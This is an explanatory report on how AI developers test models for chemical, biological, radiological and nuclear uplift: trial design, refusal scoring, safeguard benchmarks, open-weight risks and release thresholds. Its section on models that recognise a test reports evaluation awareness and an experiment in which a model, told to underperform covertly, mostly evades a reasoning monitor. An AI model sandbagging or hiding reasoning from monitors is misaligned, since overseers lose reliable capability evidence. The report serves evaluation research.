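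n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level in a test for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.132, this gives 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.00436, or about 317. Researchers would need roughly 320 people per group, more than four times as many as took part. A test for improvement only, which Hong and colleagues used, would still need about 250 per group.

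The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 to show a statistically significant improvement, but a doubling would be expected to produce only about ten. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

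An easier task would raise success rates and make a trial of a given size more informative, but it is less likely to be one that stops real attackers. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, because otherwise there is little room for uplift to appear. This works well if the model helps enormously, but if it only raises success from 1% to 2%, the trial needs about 2,300 people per group by the same formula. Measuring partial progress, as both teams did, is probably the most practical compromise.

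### Comparing a model with another model

So far the comparison group has had the internet but no AI model, so the experiments measure the total help that a model gives. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* paper sets the baseline at other publicly available research or tools, giving internet search, scientific literature and community forums as examples. But other AI models are publicly available tools too, and if assessors include them in the baseline, the experiments measure only what the new model adds.

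Reflection AI took this second approach with its open-weight model Beam. The company said it aimed to ensure that the release would not add to existing risk. It recruited 20 people without scientific or technical backgrounds. Ten used Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus from a historical pandemic, with no other resources, and they didn't know which model they were using. A specialist graded each plan on 14 indicators, whose weighted results made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the required stages.

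The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, so both medians were zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average falls to about 1.1.

Reflection AI reads this as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, and concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial doesn't support the second conclusion, because without a group that had no AI, it can't measure how much either model helps. The low scores do suggest that most novices can't produce a good plan in five hours with these models. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, so the test was too hard to reveal much about the differences between them, and five hours is a short time for someone planning an attack.

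The high scorer matters more than the word "outlier" suggests, because the danger comes from the rare person who does unusually well rather than from the average user. Groups of ten are too small to show whether that result was a fluke or whether one novice in ten could do the same. Part of the gap may also come from Beam's willingness to help rather than its ability, since in a separate test Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%.

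A good argument for measuring added risk is that if an attacker can already download Kimi K3, withholding a weaker model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of something useful. But small additions accumulate. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, seven releases would nearly double it (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's assessment, so no developer has to account for the total increase.

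Small trials make it easier for a new model to pass a comparison with an existing one. Even a study ten times the size of Reflection AI's would struggle to detect a 10% improvement, so a developer that treats "no significant difference from an existing model" as a pass will pass almost every time. Developers could reduce the problem by including a third group with no AI, which would show the total risk as well as the risk added by the new model.

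### What a null result can show, and for how long

A model may have an effect even if a trial's result is statistically insignificant. How reassuring the result is depends on which effect sizes the data exclude and how much uplift would matter. If a developer would worry only about a fivefold increase, Hong and colleagues' result is fairly reassuring, since the upper end of the interval is 2.62 for both the core sequence and a typical task. If a doubling would be serious, the trial can't rule it out. Developers should therefore decide before a trial what size of effect would change their plans, so that they can't choose a convenient threshold afterwards.

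The trial was still informative, partly because it measured what novices can do unaided, which people had previously had to guess. One of the researchers who ran it writes in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But the trial tested novices doing standard laboratory work, so it provides little direct evidence about experts who use a model to design something new. The researcher expects trials with such experts to be much harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

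The results also go out of date quickly. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. Participants had access to two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last few weeks, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the strongest. Newer models may make fewer of the DNA errors that held participants back, and people may get better at using them. A null result from the trial therefore can't show that a model released afterwards is below a capability threshold.

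Repeating the trial for every release isn't realistic. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year instead, with several models in each, and using them to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. Much of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. A model could then be on the market for months before anyone measured its effect in a laboratory. The post accepts this delay only if the developer can still tighten safeguards afterwards, which isn't possible with an open-weight model such as Beam.

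## Chemical, radiological and nuclear risk

The laboratory trials and most of the question tests described so far concern biology. Their results don't carry over to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, because attackers face different obstacles in each domain. In biology, as Romero-Severson and colleagues note, an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. For nuclear weapons, the material is a major obstacle. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) points out that governments monitor nuclear materials extensively and restrict the relevant information. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so an attacker doesn't need a nuclear bomb design but still has to obtain the material and avoid detection.

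Records of past plots and thefts suggest that chemical attackers mostly fail to cause harm on a large scale, while radiological and nuclear plots tend to fail earlier. Amazon's researchers took figures from two databases of known cases for a study published in July 2026. Attackers used an agent in 214 of the 387 chemical plots (55%) in which someone apparently meant to release one, but only 11 plots caused 100 or more casualties. They used an agent in 23 of 89 biological plots (26%) and 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%), and none of these caused 100 casualties. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 recorded thefts or similar transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. The databases leave out plots that nobody discovered.

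A model that troubleshoots laboratory work well might therefore add a lot of risk in one domain and very little in another. Amazon's researchers argue that technical help matters more for chemical and biological weapons, while operational help, such as planning and avoiding the police, is the greater concern for nuclear smuggling. A virology test can't measure how well a model gives operational help.

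### What system cards cover

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about their leading models of 2025. Google DeepMind ran the broadest tests, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including multiple-choice questions on chemistry and open-ended questions from specialists on radiological and nuclear subjects. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in a combined biological and chemical category, but the tests the Institute lists for it cover biology and general laboratory work. Meta said it had assessed whether Llama 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave no details of its methods.

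xAI tested Grok 4's chemistry with one benchmark, the chemical part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, on which two versions of the model scored 83% and 85%. It called this strong knowledge and added filters for requests about chemical weapons. It did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities at all. xAI reasoned that restrictions on the relevant information make models less likely to have trained on it, and that controls on nuclear materials make the ingredients of a nuclear weapon difficult to acquire. The argument is fairly convincing for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for radiological ones, because xAI's point about materials concerns only what a nuclear weapon needs. A company would also struggle to test the nuclear part itself, since the most telling questions would draw on classified information, which is one reason for governments to do it.

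Anthropic's reports have narrowed in scope. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, has a section on CBRN evaluations but lists only biological results in it. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading that named all four domains. By April, the equivalent section for Claude Mythos Preview covered only chemical and biological risk, with one heading for chemistry and several for biology, including two for uplift trials. The May report on Claude Opus 4.8 also lists only chemical and biological weapons under Anthropic's safety framework.

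Judging chemical and biological risk together can hide how little evidence there is on the chemical side. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that this is probably right, but notes that only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, the conclusion about chemical risk depends heavily on who they were.

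OpenAI's newer tests also focus mostly on biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several that OpenAI uses as indicators for its highest capability threshold, such as predicting how mutations change a protein's function and how viruses that infect bacteria evolve. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts when setting the provisional pass marks. These tests give no information about radiological or nuclear planning.

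Amazon has tried to cover all four domains. In *Evaluating the critical risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, the company used benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies, and judged the model safe to release, but the coverage was uneven. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the automated tests included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and two sets of questions on biological laboratory work, none of which covers radiological or nuclear weapons. The OECD also says outside specialists tested chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios, but doesn't mention radiological ones. The clearest warning in Amazon's next large study was in the radiological domain.

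### How Amazon's study worked

Amazon sets its CBRN threshold at "material uplift" beyond what publicly available research and tools provide. The July 2026 study turned this phrase into a numerical rule and applied it to a model Amazon had not yet released. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. They report 527 participants, but the published group sizes add up to 531.

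The participants were novices, but for chemical, biological and radiological planning Amazon required some relevant education, on the grounds that people without it couldn't act on a model's advice. The nuclear part had no such requirement. Amazon also excluded people who already knew enough to plan an attack alone, so the study can't show whether the model helps experts.

Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and goal. The nuclear scenario stopped at acquiring and moving material, and didn't include building a weapon. Amazon divided the participants in each domain into three groups of roughly equal size:

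- The internet group wrote a plan in one six-hour session without the model.
- The model group did the same with the model.
- The revision group wrote a plan without the model on one day, then had four hours on another day to improve it with the model.

This design measures two kinds of help. The first, which Amazon calls generative uplift, is how much better people's plans are when they write them from scratch with the model. To estimate it, the researchers compared the model group's plans with all the plans written without the model, including the revision group's originals. The second, revisionist uplift, is how much a plan that someone has already written improves when they revise it with the model. The researchers estimated this by comparing each revised plan with its original.

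Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Staff removed any remarks that revealed its involvement. Technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete. Operational experts, many of them from the military, intelligence or law enforcement, judged whether the attacker would be caught. At least two of each kind assessed every plan, and Amazon brought in another when they disagreed widely. Amazon also told the technical graders not to penalise plans for using short bullet points. Zhang and colleagues found that people using models wrote longer answers, so this instruction should reduce the advantage of length.

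### The decision rule and the results

Amazon's researchers counted uplift as material if at least one of the graders' measures passed two tests. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons to guard against false alarms. It also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, such as ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans.

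Three further criteria applied only to the plans written or revised with the model. At least 10% of these plans had to reach expert level in scientific instruction. More than 70% had to involve the model giving practical instructions, which the researchers detected by searching the conversations for keywords. The graders' average estimates of success had to exceed thresholds based on the historical record. Amazon would declare overall uplift in a domain only if the model met all the criteria for that domain.

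The table shows the results for every criterion except the keyword criterion, which the model met easily in every domain. Each estimate of success is the lower of the technical experts' average and the operational experts' average. The historical thresholds are in brackets.

| Domain | Material uplift | Plans at expert level | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
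| Chemical | no | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | no | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | no | 26% | 8% (17%), for the material only | not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. This is some evidence against xAI's assumption that models wouldn't meaningfully help in that domain, though Amazon tested a different model a year later. Biology, where developers do most of their testing, gave the least cause for concern.

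Amazon found no material uplift in the chemical domain, although 69% of the assisted chemical plans reached expert level. Both can be true because the expert-level criterion has no comparison group. If people with only the internet also wrote scientifically sound plans, the model could give excellent instruction and still add very little. Amazon therefore describes expert-level instruction as something the model can do in every domain rather than a sign of which domain is most dangerous.

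The historical thresholds have no comparison group either, and they differ so much between domains that they partly determine the result. The radiological threshold for delivering a weapon is only 7% because so few known plots got that far. If Amazon had used the same threshold everywhere, all four domains would have reached 7%, but none would have reached the biological threshold of 26%. A plan that looks more likely to succeed than past plots is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the model improved the plan.

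### Whether the radiological result meets the rule

Amazon reports material uplift in the radiological domain, which under its own rule requires a significant gain for both new and revised plans. But the only significant radiological gain it describes is in the technical quality of new plans. Its recommendation for further work is also to study why the model helped people create plans, with no mention of revision. Technical experts gave the model group's new radiological plans an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, and its revised plans only 17%. These figures don't show how much the revised plans had improved on their originals, so they can't establish whether the result meets the rule. If the revised plans didn't improve significantly on any measure that also improved for new plans, it doesn't, and Amazon should have reported no material uplift in any domain.

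Amazon cautiously treated the result as a warning anyway, but a developer that followed the rule literally could have dismissed the study's clearest warning sign.

Requiring both kinds of uplift is also hard to justify as a measure of danger, because an attacker who writes a good plan from scratch with the model doesn't need it to improve an old one as well. Amazon's reason is that agreement between the two comparisons makes a chance result less likely. But its researchers also report that the comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain, and conclude that they measure fundamentally different things. If so, failing to find one kind of uplift is weak evidence against the other.

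Requiring both comparisons to succeed can miss many real effects. Suppose the model helps in both ways, and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the comparisons were independent, both would succeed only 64% of the time, so Amazon would miss real uplift in more than a third of such studies. They aren't fully independent, because both use the revision group's original plans. The correction for multiple comparisons also makes each one harder to pass. In the radiological domain, 35 people planned with the model from the start and 85 wrote plans without it. With groups of this size, the averages would have to differ by about 0.56 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting an effect without a correction, and by almost 0.8 with a correction for, say, 20 comparisons.

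The 10% requirement can also miss large proportional increases in the risk of rare outcomes. An increase in the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 8% would be eightfold, but it would not meet the requirement because the gain is only seven percentage points. Technical experts gave the assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the gain would have been too small to count even if the unassisted plans had had no chance. A rule based on proportional increases would catch such cases, but it would be more sensitive to noise when the starting figure is close to zero.

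Another flaw could overstate the model's help. The revision group first worked without the model, then had four extra hours with it, and nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement might therefore have come from the extra time and a fresh look at the problem. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the internet would have separated these effects from the model's help.

A plan's score is also an uncertain guide to what would happen if someone tried to carry it out. Amazon acknowledges that graders could only project whether a plan would work, because nobody is allowed to test it. Their estimates of mass casualties look high compared with the historical record. Technical experts gave the assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering a weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every attack that went ahead would cause mass casualties.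 In the record Amazon used, only about one in twenty attacks did. The scores are probably more useful for comparing plans than for estimating real probabilities.

### The mitigation and the retest

Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon trained it on examples targeting the kinds of radiological help the study had identified and updated its content moderation system. It then repeated the test under the same framework and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is how such a study should affect a release, and Amazon deserves some credit for publishing a result that reflected badly on its own model.

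The retest is harder to judge than the original study because Amazon reports the outcome but not the number of participants or the change in scores. A model could pass a smaller retest without having become any less helpful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, would not settle what Amazon should have disclosed, because it is written for chemical and biological evaluations and doesn't yet cover all the relevant details of uplift studies.

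A pass would also be hard to interpret. Refusal training and answer filters can stop an ordinary participant from getting help without removing the model's knowledge. The retest then measures how well the safeguards work against people who may not be trying hard to get past them. That is useful before a release, but it isn't evidence that the model can no longer help a more determined attacker.

Amazon chose the rule, ran the study and decided that the retest was satisfactory. The company stated its main criteria in advance, which limits how far it could adjust them to suit the results, and the graders didn't know which plans the model had helped with. Neither precaution addresses the choice of a strict rule, or a retest whose data outsiders can't examine. Amazon could fix much of this by publishing the retest's group sizes and scores, which would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon.

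## Which version of the model is tested

Amazon's retest may have measured its safeguards rather than its model's ability, and every CBRN test has a similar problem. A score applies only to the version of the model tested and the conditions of the test, and the public may get a different version under different conditions.

Developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training, and testers often receive a nearly final one. Testers then choose the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) and which tools it can use. The safeguards may be on or off. SecureBio, for example, had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters off. It ran its question tests on the later checkpoint at a very high reasoning effort. Those scores are good evidence of the knowledge that checkpoint contained,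 but they only weakly indicate what a member of the public could get from the finished product.

Even a model's name can be ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna but kept the July versions running in some of its products. It ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way. These settings make sense for estimating ordinary behaviour, but an attacker would presumably choose the highest setting available.

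### Why one measurement is not enough

Assessors need to know what a model can do without safeguards and what a user can get from it with safeguards in place. The first shows how much harm could result if the safeguards fail, and the second shows whether they work.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues illustrated this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. On a knowledge test alone, the two models would have looked equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the knowledge questions, so a failure of its safeguards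 would have mattered less than a failure of o1's. Most developers at the time published only one of the two measurements.

More recently, SecureBio tested the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" variant with neither filters nor learned refusals. The railfree variant set a new high score on a test about screening DNA orders, whereas the launch candidate refused the task outright.

### How to count refusals

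Testers often have only a version that refuses some questions, so they have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 36% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the tester leaves them out. The 60% figure is called a refusal-corrected score.

The data show only that the model's true score is between 36% and 76%. The 36% figure assumes that the model would have got every refused question wrong, which is unlikely. The 60% figure assumes that it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, but models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. The true score would be 48% if the model could answer 30% of the refused questions correctly, 68% if it could answer 80%, and 76% if it could answer all of them.

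OpenAI reports the top of this range for its own biological tests, as a deliberately cautious estimate. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's score as 63.3% before adjustment and 90% after. If every refusal originally scored zero, the model refused 16 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly.

| Treatment of refusals | Worked example | GPT-6 Astra, practical knowledge |
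|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 36% | 63% |
| Leave out | 60% | 86% |
| Count as right | 76% | 90% |

OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so the model scores below it with the first method and above it with the other two.

A model's score is less informative when the model refuses more questions. In SecureBio's results for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 0.1% of questions, so its score hardly depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused 35%, which leaves a 35-point range of possible scores. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. Its refusal-corrected score was higher than GPT-5.5's, but it is nearly worthless for comparison because it is based on fewer than one in ten questions.

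Even a modest refusal rate can change which model scores higher. On World-Class Bio, GPT-5.4 had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2%, and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, so it answered about 48% of the whole test correctly. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 4.9% and answered at least 50% correctly.

It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal either. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave information that would have met many of the original task's requirements. In one planning task it made a refusal statement in every run and still scored points. Testers lose evidence of the model's ability if they discard all such runs, but they overestimate its safeguards if they record the runs as safe.

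A helpful-only model avoids most of these difficulties, but removing refusals can change its performance in other ways. OpenAI ran helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra on its newer biological design tests. The helpful-only version did worse than the standard one at predicting how mutations change a protein's function (0.35 against 0.40, where higher is better) and slightly better at predicting which cells a virus can enter (0.45 against 0.42). The cautious approach is to test both versions and use the better score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

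### Getting the model to do its best

Even a model that doesn't refuse can score below its ability. OpenAI calls its capability scores a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer attempts might bring out more. Sometimes the cause is trivial. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign literally into their answers, which led the scoring program to treat a clear choice as no answer. A poor harness can lower scores more, as it did when Kimi K3's score fell to zero on the protein-sequence tool.

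The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. The higher figure is relevant when the attacker can recognise a correct answer. For some design tasks, a program can check the output, so the attacker can keep the best of many attempts. A novice asking for laboratory advice may not be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and then the average success rate is probably a better guide.

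Good elicitation therefore starts from what a determined attacker could do. Assessors should use a helpful-only version at the highest reasoning effort, with suitable tools and a harness in which the model works well. They should also report how the score changed as they put more effort into elicitation. If it was still rising when they stopped, they haven't found the model's limit. Outside assessors may need the developer's help. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI also made suggestions to SecureBio, which kept control of its methods.

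Assessors also need to examine what the model did as well as its score, because a score can mislead in either direction. In one of OpenAI's protein-binding tests, the model had to find the working candidate among five without knowing that there was only one. Some intermediate checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from the name of a software variable. A model that knows this would succeed 20% of the time by guessing, and OpenAI's warning level was only 30%. The version OpenAI tested for release scored zero, while the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, so the zero is hard to interpret as a simple lack of ability. OpenAI is retiring the test.

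### Measuring the safeguards

For the second measurement, SecureBio built BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides the prompts into three groups. The first has 249 prompts on the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone. The second has 149 prompts on research that could also help an attacker, which models should answer only for verified researchers. The third has 144 harmless prompts, some of them close to the boundary. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), notes that most access policies don't distinguish between verified researchers and the general public.

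GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts, so it rarely got in the way of legitimate users, but it refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the top models refuse over 90%. If the percentages apply to the full set, it answered about 135 of the 398 prompts that it should have refused to answer for members of the public. GPT-6 Astra later refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and answered 95.3% of the safe ones. On the same assumption, that is about 67 fewer high-risk answers and about five more unnecessary refusals, which seems a good trade.

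OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better. On its internal test of the model's trained behaviour, 94.3% of responses to severe biological prompts and 91.1% of responses to dual-use prompts were safe. The two organisations used different prompts, and OpenAI can count an answer as safe if it stays general, while BioTIER checks for an outright block or a response that doesn't substantively answer. The results can therefore differ without either test being wrong, and a claim that a model refuses dangerous requests means little without definitions of "dangerous request" and "refusal".

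BioTIER is a limited measure of protection. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34% of the requests, but an answer may contain very little of use to an attacker, so 34% is not the share that produced dangerous help. But SecureBio also found stark gaps in current safeguards on particular topics, and a high average refusal rate won't stop an attacker who needs help with one of them. SecureBio had not yet tested how well the refusals hold up against people trying to get past them.

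Results go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. In the three months SecureBio spent finishing the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, and its performance on the safe prompts did not decline. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse. A system card can therefore describe safeguards that the developer has since strengthened or relaxed.

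### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. According to the OpenAI system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. These were not biological tests, and a model can notice a test without changing its answers.

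The specific worry with CBRN tests is that a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the finding among the most important facts about the launch.

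This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra held back in its biological tests, since it was following instructions in the experiment. But a model can't easily fake a high score, so the possibility of holding back mainly makes low scores less reliable, and developers rely on low scores to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. GPT-6 Astra stayed below the warning level on all four tests for OpenAI's highest biological threshold, with two scores almost identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newer model may be no better at those tasks, but weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could produce the same scores, so assessors need other evidence, such as results after further training on similar tasks.

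### Open-weight models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after release, as Google did. A developer that releases an open-weight model can't add a filter to the copies people have downloaded, or recall them. Steph Guerra told RAND that her team had tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors.

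A test with safeguards in place therefore covers only the use of an open-weight model as published. The release decision should depend on what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals and trained it further. There is some experimental support for GovAI's warning that leaving out training data is not robust protection. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had filtered its training data, and found that the protection could fail when the model was later modified. The developer also needs a safety margin for tools and harnesses that don't exist yet, because people will keep building better ones long after the release.

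Few developers test this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one was evaluated with all four approaches the paper recommends, and most were evaluated with none. These approaches are not an agreed standard, but the result suggests that developers mostly still use methods designed for closed models.

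Some assessments compare the new model with existing open-weight models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's coding model performed at or below the level of three similar models on chemical and biological tests. This comparison is a reasonable estimate of added risk if refusals are rare, as they were in that assessment. If the new model refuses more often than the older ones, as Beam did, it can look less capable than it is, and an attacker can remove those refusals.

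Guerra also pointed out that open-weight models are central to research and that closed models can be tampered with too. Both points are relevant to whether a release is worthwhile, but neither makes an open-weight model's safeguards harder to remove. Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, and even the best open-weight model on BioTIER refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts. If that estimate is right, a closed model's safeguards may keep a new ability out of general reach for only a few months.

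## From test results to a release decision

A safety framework describes a dangerous ability in a sentence or two, but tests produce scores. Someone at the developer therefore has to judge whether the scores put the model above or below the threshold.

### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds. The lower one covers a model's ability to help people with little expertise make known weapons, and the higher one mainly concerns new weapons. Google DeepMind had a single CBRN threshold in the September 2025 version of its framework.

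| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could be catastrophic | CB-2: can stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human |
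| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | none in that version |

*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's definitions, gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic technical background. Only Google DeepMind's threshold covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

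None of these definitions contains a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The two readings require very different evidence. Even the laboratory trial with 153 participants had practically no chance of detecting help that works for only 0.01% of novices.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a model rated High, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. Before the external launch of a model that has reached the relevant threshold, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic carries protections over from one CB-1 model to the next, so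 Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's transparency page.

CB-2 is less of a yes-or-no threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of the chapter on safety evaluations in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, notes that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on such thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports covering all its models.

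Crossing a threshold doesn't settle how strict the safeguards must be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5 remained a CB-1 model throughout, but users could do much more biology with it after the change.

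The definitions change too. According to the public change log for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.3, effective May 26, revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes, but it looks like more than that, because a model that helped such a team a great deal without replacing its best specialists could have crossed the old threshold and still be below the new one. Version 3.4 followed on July 8, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

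OpenAI's definitions in the table are the ones it applied in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework that month, after GPT-6.2 Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after Astra's release, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. These changes affect procedure and do not set new biological thresholds.

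### How OpenAI turns scores into a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a good example of a decision rule in use. It gives a warning level for each test and explains where that level comes from. The table shows the results for the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Warning level | Source of the level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | roughly the top fifth of 36 virologists | above |
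| Errors in published protocols | 54% | top fifth of 19 scientists | 44%, below |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | most common expert answers | above, counting refusals as right |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | top fifth of 12 scientists | above |
| **Critical** | | | |
| Picking the protein that binds | 30% | survey of 20 experts, staff judgement | below |
| DNA sequence design | beats a free design program 90% of the time | survey of 20 experts, staff judgement | below |
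| Predicting how virus shells perform | 0.600 | not given in the update | not run |

OpenAI treated the model as High because it scored above the warning level on three of the four High tests. It treated the model as below Critical because the model did not score above the warning level on either of the two Critical tests the company ran. OpenAI skipped the third Critical test because it decides by majority, so the result couldn't have changed the verdict. The July version of the model had scored 0.529 on that test.

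The reasoning behind the 30% level is that errors compound in a long project. An attacker who needed to complete five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, would get through all of them about once in 400 attempts. By that argument, 30% is a fairly cautious alarm threshold, although a patient expert could repeat a failed step instead of starting again.

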